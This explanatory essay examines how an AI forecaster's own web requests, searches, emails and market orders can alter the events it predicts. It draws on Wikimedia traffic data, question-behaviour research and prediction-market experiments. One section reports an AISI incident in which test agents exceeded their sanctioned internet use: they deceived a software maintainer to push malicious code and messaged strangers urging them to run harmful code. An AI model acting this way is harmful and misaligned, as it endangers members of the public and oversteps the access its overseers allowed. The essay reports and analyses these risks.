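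Under the standard, a safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and the standard treats this as safe even though a full log could crash the server. Clicking on an advert also sends a safe request, and often charges the advertiser. The client is not accountable for these effects because it did not ask for them. *Method Semantics*, a teaching page, adds that a server may update its metrics or charge an internal account when it answers a GET request. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard for a newer method from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), likewise defines safety in terms of the resource that the client requests, and does not rule out other changes.

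"Safe" therefore only defines who is responsible for a request's effects, but a forecaster needs to know whether the request has any. For example, if the forecaster's page view pushes a counter past the threshold in a forecasting question, it changes the outcome, even though the forecaster only asked to read the page.

Some sites also break the rule. In 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links but was meant to send only safe requests. A commenter in a forum discussion of the system objected that on many websites a GET request does far more than waste bandwidth. Browsers used to load links aggressively before anyone clicked on them, and they cut back partly because users were accidentally logging themselves out, deleting files and banning people. Fielding and colleagues require site owners to prevent such accidents. If an address ends in something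 like "do=delete", the owner must disable the deletion for GET requests, because automated programs will follow every link they find.

The commenter's examples mostly involve users who have logged in. An AI forecaster that browses without an account has no files to delete and can't ban anyone. It can still trigger a link that works for anyone, such as one that records a vote in an informal online poll. A forecaster asked who will win that poll could cast a vote by opening every link on the page.

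### When a counter decides the question

Some forecasting questions resolve based on a count of page views, downloads or searches, and research can add to that count directly. If 50 bots are forecasting how many views a Wikipedia article will get over ten days, and each opens the article four times a day, they add 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 views.

Whether this matters depends on how many other people read the article. The table below is for a forecast of whether views will exceed their usual ten-day total by more than 10%. It assumes that ten-day totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%.

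| | Article with 300 views a day | Article with 100,000 views a day |
|---|---|---|
| Usual total over ten days | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views added by the bots | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Increase | 67% | 0.2% |
| Threshold in the question | 3,300 | 1,100,000 |
| Chance of exceeding it without the bots | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Chance of exceeding it with the bots | Almost 100% | 16.4% |

On the less popular article, the bots' own views determine the outcome, though their forecasts may not account for this. Each bot adds only 40 views, or 1.3% of the usual total, so it could reasonably ignore its own effect. A bot that forecasts 16% from the article's past views will get a Brier score of about 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. A bot that accounts for the views added by the other 49 can forecast nearly 100% and score close to zero.

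Metaculus had 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament. If each had opened the less popular article once, they would have raised its ten-day total by 6%. Actual traffic could be lower, because bots that read a stored copy from a search provider would have added nothing. It could also be higher, because a system that runs ten copies of a model on each question, as Bridgewater's does, could request the same page ten times for a single forecast.

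### How Wikimedia and Google filter their counts

How the bots read the article determines whether their 2,000 views appear in the published total. Wikimedia's *Page views* explains that a request for an article counts if the server delivers the article or confirms that the reader's stored copy is current. Requests through Wikimedia's programming interface (API) count only if they come from the mobile app. A bot therefore adds no page views if it reads Wikipedia through the API or if the site refuses its request.

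Wikimedia then sorts the views it counts into three categories. It labels a view "spider" if the visitor's user agent identifies it as a bot, and "automated" if Wikimedia's detection rules identify other traffic as automated. Everything else counts as human. A question writer can resolve a question using only human views, which largely protects it from bots that identify themselves.

Bots that look like people are harder to exclude. According to a report on Wikimedia's bug tracker, about half of the entries in Russian Wikipedia's list of the 200 most viewed pages for March 14, 2017 were false. A bot had apparently gone through the encyclopedia alphabetically from titles beginning with "Бе", viewing the first of them about 7,480 times each. Wikimedia later started a project to label such traffic separately. The project's page gave the official share of bot requests as about 20% and estimated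 that the true share was 5 to 8 percentage points higher.

Even with the new labels, the detection system missed some automated traffic. In another case on the bug tracker, this made view counts rise sharply on many pages. Wikimedia replied that such traffic is hard to catch because it usually comes from many network addresses and user agents. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports a larger case from May 2025, when Wikimedia recorded unusually high traffic and later found that some of the visitors it had counted as people were bots built to evade its detection.

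As far as anyone knows, none of these bots was forecasting anything, but the 50 bots in the example could evade detection even if nobody designed them to. They belong to different developers, run on different machines and each open the article only four times a day. Detection code that looks for large, sharp spikes could easily miss them.

Google Trends figures are harder to influence. They measure a search term's popularity over time, based on a sample of searches. Google divides the number of searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the result from 0 to 100. It removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, most automated searches, and searches made by its own AI Mode and AI Overviews. In rare cases it leaves automated searches in, because removing them would show the senders that Google had identified those searches as automated.

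Google Trends shows 0 for terms that very few people search for, which keeps a forecaster's searches from affecting the most obscure ones. The random noise Google adds to protect privacy is most visible in terms with few searches. For very popular terms, a few thousand extra searches are too small a share to show. A forecaster could therefore shift the result of a Trends question only if the term was just popular enough to register and Google failed to recognise the searches as automated. Many forecasters use other search providers, so their queries don't add to Google's count.

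Metaculus' *MiniBench* describes a series of forecasting contests for bots, each lasting about two weeks with roughly 60 automated questions. Metaculus lists Google Trends among the public data sources used to create and resolve these questions, so bots could be searching for a term while Google is counting searches for it. There is no published evidence that this has changed a result, and Google's filters make it unlikely for most terms.

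Question writers can prevent the overlap by closing a question before the count begins. Metaculus' *Will the total interest in Effective Altruism on Google Trends in 2030* (2018) asks whether searches for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, will be at least a fifth as common in 2030 as in 2017. Forecasting closes on January 31, 2029, eleven months before 2030 begins, so searches made to research a forecast can't add to the 2030 total.

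People also bet on search counts. Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets, lists a market on who would come first in Google's 2025 ranking of people, with 1,843 traders and a trading volume of $20 million. Those traders and their software could hardly affect a worldwide ranking by researching the question, because so many other people search for the names at the top.

Download counts are easier to inflate when few people want the file. If the question is whether a new software package will reach 500 downloads this month, a forecaster that installs the package to see whether it works adds one download to the count. Ten copies of the forecaster, each starting on a fresh machine, might add ten.

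### When someone else reads the query

Searches can also affect an event when people treat them as evidence. Epidemiologists have used Google searches to estimate flu activity, and economists have used them to forecast consumer spending. Companies sell the same data to investors. TickerTrends' *Google Search* offers search trends as an early indicator of business momentum, with a delay of about a week.

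Finance researchers have tested whether such data predicts share prices. In *In Search of Attention* (2011), Da, Engelberg and Gao studied Google searches from 2004 to 2008 for the ticker symbols of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. An increase in searches for a company's ticker predicted a higher share price over the next two weeks and a reversal within the year. They interpret the searches as measuring the attention of individual investors, who push up the price when they buy.

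A forecaster's search would not necessarily raise the price, because people who search for a ticker may go on to buy the shares, and a forecaster usually doesn't. Da and colleagues estimated something like P(y | r), while the forecaster needs P(y | do(r)). Its search could raise the price if traders saw it in the data and mistook it for interest from buyers, but a few searches for a large company would not show up in the data.

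Downloads of company filings can reveal more because they sometimes identify who is interested. In *IQ from IP* (2020), Chen, Cohen and colleagues used logs from 2004 to 2015 of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, to work out which institutional investors were downloading reports of share trades by company insiders. An institution's purchases of shares in companies it had tracked this way earned over 12% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than its other purchases.

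An outsider who could see an institution's downloads of company filings as they happened would have a good reason to copy that institution. Suppose a hedge fund's AI forecaster repeatedly downloads the filings of a possible takeover target. An observer might infer that the fund expects a bid and buy the shares, which would raise their price. If the forecaster's question is whether the price will pass $50 this month, its research has made that more likely. But the observer would need fast access to the download log and a way to trace the requests to the fund. A forecaster that reads a data provider's stored copy of the filings would not leave that record.

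Search suggestions could expose other people to a forecaster's query. Google says that these suggestions come from real searches and include common and trending ones. If enough forecasters searched for whether the small bank was insolvent, a depositor who typed the bank's name might see "insolvent" as a suggestion and become alarmed. A single forecaster is very unlikely to cause this, and Google removes some suggestions under its policies. But a small bank gets few searches on an ordinary day, so it might take far fewer searches to produce the suggestion than it would for a large bank.

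Forecasters may also mislead one another. If many of them search for the bank, another forecaster might see the rise in searches and conclude that depositors are worried. This is like a forecaster treating its own searches as evidence, but it would be hard to correct because each forecaster knows only about its own searches.

Security specialists have long had to consider what their research reveals to the people they investigate. In passive reconnaissance, they gather information without contacting the target's systems, for example from a search index or an archive. In active reconnaissance, they send something to those systems, such as a scan for open network ports, which the target may detect.

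The distinction is also useful for AI forecasters. If the question is whether a company will suffer a data breach this month, searching stored news is passive, and the company won't know about it. Testing the company's login page for weaknesses is active reconnaissance, and the security team may fix them in response, which lowers the chance of a breach. Reading an ordinary page on the company's website falls between the two, because the company receives the request but has little reason to notice it among those from other visitors. The search provider can still see searches that the company can't, which matters if the question is about the provider.

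### When requests load or change the site

AI traffic as a whole has already changed how websites operate. Mueller and colleagues report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, mostly because of programs that collect material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources, because they also request pages that hardly anybody else reads. People tend to read the same popular pages, which are already in a nearby cache.

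Mueller and colleagues say that growing bot traffic leaves Wikimedia less capacity for sudden surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article got more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the normal network traffic. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

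Other figures suggest the growth is general, although companies measure it differently. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, and its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts the non-human share of internet traffic above 50%. PPC Land, using Cloudflare's data, reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week to June 5, 2026. Both figures include every kind of bot, from search engines to scrapers, so they don't measure how much AI systems use the web for research.

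Training accounted for 52% of AI crawler requests in June 2026, by Cloudflare's count. The closest category to a forecaster's research is "user action" crawling, in which, as Search Engine Journal explains, a bot visits sites in response to a question someone has asked a chatbot. Cloudflare found that such crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) gives similar evidence from the security company Human Security, whose customers saw scraping for immediate use rise sevenfold in 2025. Such scraping made up 32% of their AI-driven traffic.

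AI forecasters contribute very little to Wikimedia's traffic. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* puts that traffic at about 25 billion page views a month. If all 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament had opened ten Wikimedia pages for each of the 297 questions, they would have made about 514,000 requests in just over three months, or roughly 0.0006% of the page views in that period.

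The total traffic can still change the answer to a question about the site. In March 2026, Wikimedia began limiting how many requests each user can make through its APIs. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) attributes the decision to the load from automated requests and reports that about 33% of API requests came from unidentified senders. If forecasters had been asked in January whether Wikimedia would introduce such limits by April, AI traffic would have been part of the reason for a Yes, but their own research requests would have had almost no effect on the answer.

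Wikimedia has also signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* notes that these deals can be read as a way to recover the cost of AI traffic. Many other sites refuse AI bots. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), a marketing company's analysis of Cloudflare data, finds that sites rejected 17.1% of AI-bot requests in early October 2026, up from 9.6% in July. Bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question received the page in only 24.4% of their requests. An AI forecaster may therefore be blocked from a site because of what other bots did.

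A small website could be more sensitive than Wikipedia. Suppose that an election board promises to publish its results online by midnight, and hundreds of bots are forecasting whether it will meet the deadline. Its server normally handles a few hundred visitors an hour. As midnight approaches, the bots, journalists and voters all start checking the results page every few seconds. Their requests could slow the server enough to delay publication until after midnight.

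## Questions and messages sent to people

An email from an AI forecaster to a company can change an event that thousands of requests for the company's web pages would not affect. Somebody has to decide whether to answer the email and what to say, and that person may have some control over the outcome. Usually nobody at the company notices when the forecaster opens a web page.

Suppose a company has promised to start selling a new headset by March 31, and a forecaster has to give the probability that it will. The forecaster emails the press office to ask whether the launch will be delayed.

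### How a question can change its own answer

The press officer forwards the email to the product manager, who hasn't checked the schedule for two weeks. He checks it and finds that a supplier is late with a part. If he switches to another supplier, the email has made a launch by March 31 more likely. If he decides he can't make that date and moves the launch to May, the email has made a March launch less likely, because he might otherwise have kept to the original plan and just met the deadline.

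The managers also learn from the email that someone outside the company is interested in whether the launch will be delayed. They may suspect a leak and put more engineers on the project to prove the rumour wrong, even though the forecaster may ask the same thing about every launch. A system that runs ten copies of a model on each question, as Bridgewater's does, would make this worse if each copy could send email, because ten enquiries in an hour would look like a widespread rumour.

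Suppose an AI forecaster emails a company to ask whether its headset will be released on time. Before the email arrived, nobody at the company had to take a position on the release date. If the press officer replies that the headset is on track, the company has made a written promise to someone who might publish it. The product manager may then release the headset with known faults to avoid breaking that promise. The company might also issue a public statement, which retailers and customers would plan around.

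The company has reasons to say "on track" even if it isn't true, since admitting a delay could lose it orders. Suppose the forecaster starts at 70%, and the company would give this reply 95% of the time if it were going to meet the date and 80% of the time if it weren't. Ignoring any effect of the email itself, the reply raises the forecast only to (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80), or about 73%. But the reply may commit the company to the date, so the email could affect the launch more than it informs the forecaster.

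### Asking people about their own behaviour

Asking people about their own future behaviour can change it. Psychologists have studied this closely and call it the question-behaviour effect. In an experiment published in 1980, Steven Sherman asked some students to predict whether they would do something socially desirable. Of these students, 31% later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. When students predicted whether they would do something undesirable, the rate fell from 68% to 40%.

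Later experiments mostly found much smaller effects. Reviewers pool them using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average behaviour between people who answered questions and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation. The table below also shows how much each pooled effect would change the probability of an event that had a 50% chance. A standard formula for this multiplies the effect by π/√3 to get the change in log-odds.

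The three reviews in the table are *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020).

| Review | Behaviour | Tests pooled | Pooled effect | A 50% chance becomes | Stricter estimate |
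|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | All kinds | 116 | 0.24 | 61% | 0.15, adjusted for missing studies |
| Wilding and colleagues | All kinds | 94 | 0.14 | 56% | 0.08, adjusted for missing studies |
| Miles and colleagues | Health | 43 | 0.06 | 53% | −0.02, preregistered trials only |

The adjustment for missing studies matters because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find no effect. All three reviews found signs of this publication bias. Wilding and colleagues also found an effect of only 0.07 in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.20 in the rest.

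Preregistration is a stronger safeguard, because researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. Miles and colleagues found only six preregistered trials, but these included more than half of the participants in their review. Together, the six trials showed no effect (95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04), while the other 37 showed an effect of 0.09. Results varied considerably among the six, and the trials with a low risk of bias, preregistered or not, still showed an effect of 0.07. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent. In an earlier commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) called the case for using the effect in public health "currently limited".

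Wood and colleagues found a larger average effect in laboratories (0.38) than outside them (0.17), and among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12). The effect was also larger for easy behaviours than for difficult ones, and it faded with time.

Researchers don't agree on why asking people about an action can change whether they do it. One theory is that a question brings people's existing attitudes to mind, so they act on them more consistently. Another is that people who predict they will do the right thing feel uncomfortable if they then don't. A third is that imagining an action makes it easier to carry out. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these theories.

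Questions can also cause worry. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomised studies in which people who completed questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who hadn't. A forecaster that asked bank depositors about a possible run could also make them more anxious, whether or not it changed what they did with their money.

### Asking people whether they will vote

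Voting is a useful test because official records show who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say afterwards. In the earliest study, researchers asked a small group of Ohio State University students before the 1984 US presidential election whether they expected to vote. Turnout among them was 23 percentage points higher than among students who hadn't been asked.

In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) then tried the method on registered voters in Seattle. Their first experiment found no effect, but 87% of the control group voted, which left little room for an increase. The second took place before a primary election with lower turnout. Among people whom callers asked for a prediction, about 41% voted, compared with 34% of those who got a call without that question. With only 451 people, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.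 It came almost entirely from people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, which the researchers had not expected.

Larger experiments mostly failed to reproduce the effect. *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, by Gerber, Orlich and Smith, repeated the Ohio State experiment with a sample nearly ten times as large. The researchers phoned voters in a New England town just before a presidential primary in March 2000, according to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Callers asked some voters to predict whether they would vote, others to give a reason for voting, and others to do both. A control group answered only demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups.

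But callers had already asked everyone, including the control group, whether they knew where and when to vote. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a prediction question to a call about the election, while a forecaster would need to know the effect of the whole call. Mann came closer to measuring this in *Unintentional voter mobilization*, which used three large experiments during the 2002 elections in Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania. He found that taking part in a pre-election survey had no significant effect on turnout.

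The largest of these experiments suggests that the type of question matters. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, randomly assigned 287,228 Democrats in Pennsylvania to get one of several phone calls or no call before the 2008 presidential primary. Among people the callers reached, a reminder that asked whether they intended to vote raised turnout by an estimated 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Callers also asked another group about their plans for the day, including when they would go to the polls, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout in that group rose by 4.1 points.

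The planning questions raised turnout by 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household and had no significant effect on anyone else. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have often already made a plan by talking about it. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but people in one-voter households were more likely to answer "don't know" to the planning questions, which fits the explanation.

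There is also evidence that surveys do increase turnout. Swedish researchers interviewed a random half of their sample before each election and the other half afterwards. *Does Survey Participation Increase Voter Turnout?* (Persson 2014) compared the two halves in 14 studies from 1960 to 2010 and found significantly higher turnout among the people interviewed beforehand, especially those who were otherwise unlikely to vote. In some cases the effect lasted for years. Election studies ask about much more than whether someone plans to vote, which may be why their effect was clearer than that of a short phone call.

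A forecaster that polled voters would rarely change an election result. Suppose it asked 1,000 of the 2,000 registered voters in a small town about their intentions, and that this raised their turnout by 2 points. The 20 extra votes would raise the town's turnout by 1 point, which might settle a question about whether turnout will pass 50%. They would affect who wins only if the race were very close and the extra voters favoured one side. In a national election, 20 votes would make no practical difference to turnout or to who wins.

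### What carries over to one email from a machine

The voting experiments suggest that a detailed email would affect the headset launch more than a simple one. A forecaster might ask which steps remain, who is responsible for each and when they will finish. It would probably learn more this way than by asking whether the launch will slip, but the questions would also prompt the company to make a plan, as the phone calls did with voters. If the company already discusses the launch every week, it may be more like a household with several voters, and the questions would then change little.

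The reviews differ on how much the medium matters. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 for questions asked face to face, 0.10 for those asked by computer and 0.06 for those sent by post. Wood and colleagues found almost no difference between personal and impersonal contact. Neither review compared questions from people with questions from AI systems. The product manager might ignore an email he recognised as automated, or he might not realise that it was.

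Even a very small effect could matter when a forecaster is trained to improve its score. If the email had the average effect that Miles and colleagues found, 0.06, it would raise an 80% chance of an on-time launch to 81.7%. That would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score slightly more than adaptive search did in the benchmark test by Alur and colleagues. If the chance started at 50%, the same effect would barely change the score. If the true effect is zero, as the preregistered trials suggest, the email would not improve the score at all.

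The experiments on the question-behaviour effect measured health behaviours largely under a person's own control, such as going for a check-up, but a company's launch depends on many people, contracts and parts. A reminder won't help a manager who is still waiting for a component. However, a company may care a great deal about who is asking about a delay, especially if it thinks the sender is an investor or a journalist, while the people in the experiments usually had little reason to care. The experiments don't measure that reaction, so they can't set an upper limit on the effect of one email.

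Averages can hide large effects on particular people. A study of thousands of voters may find an average effect close to zero even if being called changed a few voters' minds. Those few changes hardly matter in an election, but if a forecaster emails the one manager who decides a launch date, that manager's reaction determines the outcome.

### Which AI systems contact people

Of the AI forecasters whose makers have described their research tools, none is known to email or phone people. But private firms don't have to disclose their tools, so some forecasters may contact people without outsiders knowing.

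A forecaster without an email tool may still be able to contact people. Some bots, such as GreeneiBot2, can operate a web browser, so they could fill in the contact form on a company's website. There is no sign that GreeneiBot2 has done this, but leaving out an email tool would not be enough to prevent it.

General-purpose AI agents have already contacted strangers without permission. The clearest case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, carried out in July 2026 with seven models. The challenge involved no forecasting. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

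In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used deception to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also messaged other people to try to get them to run harmful code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach people. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed.

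AISI had also switched off some of the models' safety filters, and it says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often a forecaster would email a company uninvited. They do show that an agent given internet access for one purpose may use it to contact people if that seems to help with its task. A forecaster's task is much milder, though it may also involve a question whose answer is known to someone at the company but hasn't been published.

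The agents' messages also changed what people did, even though the attack failed. The maintainer had to review and reject the code, and a member of the public examined it in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, later helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. If someone had been forecasting whether the project would tighten its rules for new contributors that month, the agent's messages could have made that outcome more likely.

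AISI is still investigating when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. A forecaster that had practised mostly on simulated companies might be confused in the same way and email a real press office, believing that nobody would read the message.

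## Orders placed on markets

Instead of emailing the headset company, a forecaster could place an order on a prediction market. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the headset launches by March 31 trades at 50 cents, which traders treat as a 50% chance. The forecaster buys some contracts to find out how many contracts other traders will sell to it, and at what price. Trading is the only sure way to find out, but it changes the market the forecaster is trying to learn about.

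When an AI forecaster places an order on a market, the order moves the price, and the forecaster may later mistake that change for other people's opinion. If the question is about a market price, the order may change the answer directly. Other people may also see the trade, take it as a sign of what will happen, and act in ways that affect the event being forecast.

### What an order can reveal

Suppose the forecaster's order raises the price from 50 to 60 cents. If the launch is going to be late, somebody who knows this will probably sell until the price is back at 50. Suppose the price falls back within a day 80% of the time if the launch will be late, and 40% of the time if it will be on time. The forecaster should then lower its probability of an on-time launch from 50% to 33% if the price falls back, and raise it to 75% if the price stays up. On average this improves its Brier score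 by about 0.04, as much as the search of stored articles in the bank example.

The forecaster learns this much only if well-informed traders are watching the market and respond to the order. If nobody is watching, the price stays at 60 cents whether or not the headset is late.

### How far an order moves the price

Some prediction markets have an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson devised a well-known formula for this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q₁ Yes contracts and q₂ No contracts, they have paid the program a total of

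C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

apart from a constant. A trader who buys contracts pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The number b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. The price of a Yes contract is e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), so it depends only on the difference between q₁ and q₂.

Suppose b is 1,000 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.50 and C is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. To raise the price to 0.60, the forecaster has to make e^(q₁/b) 1.5 times e^(q₂/b), so it buys 1,000 × ln 1.5, or about 405 contracts. C is then 1,000 × ln 2.5, or about 916, so the order costs about $223.

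*ParlayMarket* (2026) shows that a small buy order raises the price p by about p(1 − p)/b per contract, where b is the market's liquidity parameter. The same order therefore moves the price most when the price is near 50% and b is small.

| b | Price before | Price after buying 405 contracts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | $338 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | $223 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $372 |
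| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | $205 |

If the headset launches on time, the 405 contracts pay $405 and the forecaster makes a profit of $182, which equals 1,000 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.50). If it is late, the forecaster loses the $223 it paid, which matches 1,000 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = −223. The market therefore pays each trader according to how much they raise the logarithm of the actual outcome's probability. A trader who cares only about expected profit and believes the chance of an on-time launch is 70% should buy until the price is 0.70.

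An order can reveal a forecast its owner wanted to keep private. A hedge fund may show its forecast to only three traders, but if its AI buys until the price matches that forecast, anyone who looks at the market can see the number. The AI also now owns contracts that pay only if the headset launches on time, so it has a financial reason to influence the launch, in addition to any reason its score gives it.

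### When a forecaster reads its own price

Market prices contain useful information, so a forecaster has good reason to combine them with its own estimate. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance of an on-time launch from its own research, and the market price is 0.50. It averages the two, gets 60%, and buys until the price reaches 0.60. It then checks the market again, averages 70% with the new price, and gets 65%. Its forecast has risen by five points although it has learned nothing new.

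If the forecaster keeps buying until the price matches its latest forecast, its forecast rises to 67.5%, then 68.75%, and eventually approaches 70%. By then the market price is a copy of the forecaster's estimate. If the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 65% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025, and a forecast of 70% worsens it by 0.01.

A model can easily make this mistake when it sees only a list of prices. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tests language models as traders, gives the model a contract's current price and its prices on earlier days in the prompt. If the model's own orders had moved some of those prices, it could not tell from the list. When a system runs several copies of a model, one copy may buy and another may then treat the higher price as independent evidence.

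The forecaster could use the price from before its order, but then it would ignore everything other traders have done since. It could also try to subtract its own effect. Under Hanson's rule, it can calculate exactly what the price would be without its 405 contracts if all other trades stayed the same. But those trades may have been a response to its order. Suppose other traders thought 0.50 was right all along and sold until the price returned there. Subtracting the 405 contracts would give 0.40, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that other traders had become more pessimistic about the launch.

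To correct its reading properly, the forecaster has to predict how other traders would respond to an order that contained no new information, and then compare that prediction with what they did. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes an experimental market in which a program calculates the price impact of possible trades and gives the results to the AI agents before they decide. Software like this can help by giving an agent the immediate change in price, but it doesn't predict how the other traders will respond.

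### Markets with order books

Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market, use order books instead of Hanson's rule. An order book lists the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell, with the number of contracts at each price. Suppose the lowest offers to sell the headset contract are 100 contracts at 51 cents, 150 at 53 cents and 300 at 56 cents. A forecaster that buys 405 contracts takes all those at the two lower prices and 155 at 56 cents, and pays about $217.

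The latest trade is then at 56 cents. But if the best offer to buy is still 49 cents, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is 52.5 cents. A forecaster could therefore estimate its own effect quite differently depending on which price it uses. A minute later, new sellers may offer contracts at 51 cents again, or existing sellers may withdraw because they suspect that the buyer knows something.

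An order's effect on the price also depends on how the contracts on offer are distributed across prices. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) recorded the order books of 600 Polymarket markets over 52 days and found that contracts were spread more evenly across prices than researchers often assume, rather than concentrated at the best price. In such a market, even a moderate order has to go through several price levels.

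Economists usually explain the lasting part of the price change with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. As *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) describes the model, a market maker sees only the total of all orders, y. Some come from a trader who knows the asset's value and the rest are random. The market maker sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given y. This price is p = p₀ + λy, where p₀ is the earlier price and λ, known as Kyle's lambda, is the change in price per unit of orders.

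Market makers treat orders as evidence about an asset, but they can't tell who sent each one. An order from someone who knows nothing therefore moves the price as much as an equally large order from someone who knows the answer. If a forecaster buys only to see what happens, its own order raises the price, and that rise gives it no evidence about the event it is forecasting.

Estimating λ from past trades is a poor way for a forecaster to predict its own effect on the price of an event contract. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) estimates λ on Polymarket from 2022 to 2026 and gets mostly negative values, which would mean that buying a contract lowered its price. The study suggests that this happens because prices move towards 0 or 1 as contracts approach settlement, regardless of what people order. An experimenter can avoid the problem by placing orders at random and comparing the prices afterwards.

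### How long the price change lasts

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded with a currency that they could donate to charity but not withdraw as cash. In a randomly chosen third of the markets, they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third, they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

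| Time after the order | Gap between Yes and No groups | Share of the initial gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The 60-day figure is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency (then worth $2). An order worth $2 or less could therefore still affect the price two months later.

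The effect faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, prices had returned 33% of the way in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% of the way in the others. They had returned 47% of the way where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question and 23% elsewhere. Both differences fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but they fit the theory that people rely less on a market's price when they have another source.

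Earlier researchers had mostly found that such effects disappear quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related election markets and found no lasting effect. In a 2004 review, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had no discernible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase".

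These results don't necessarily conflict. Camerer withdrew his bets, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. With only two election markets, there is also little chance of detecting a modest effect that lasts for weeks. And a 5-point change on an obscure question may look plausible enough that nobody corrects it.

Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated traders who each form a belief by taking a weighted average of the market price and their own estimate. The price eventually returned about 40% of the way when traders ignored it, and not at all when they relied on it completely. If several AI forecasters average their estimates with the market price, as in the headset example, they could therefore keep one another's mistakes in the price for longer.

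From December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars, and found the effect there too. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. The gap between the groups shrank substantially over the next six days but stayed above zero every day. Nobody has run an experiment like this on the largest markets, where moving the price would cost far more.

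The persistence also makes it harder to learn from an order. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a method for detecting informed trading on Polymarket, treats price moves that continue as a possible sign of information and moves that reverse as temporary pressure from orders. But the orders in the Manifold experiment contained no information, and most of their effect remained after a week. If a forecaster's order raises the price and the price stays up, that is therefore only weak evidence that the order was informed.

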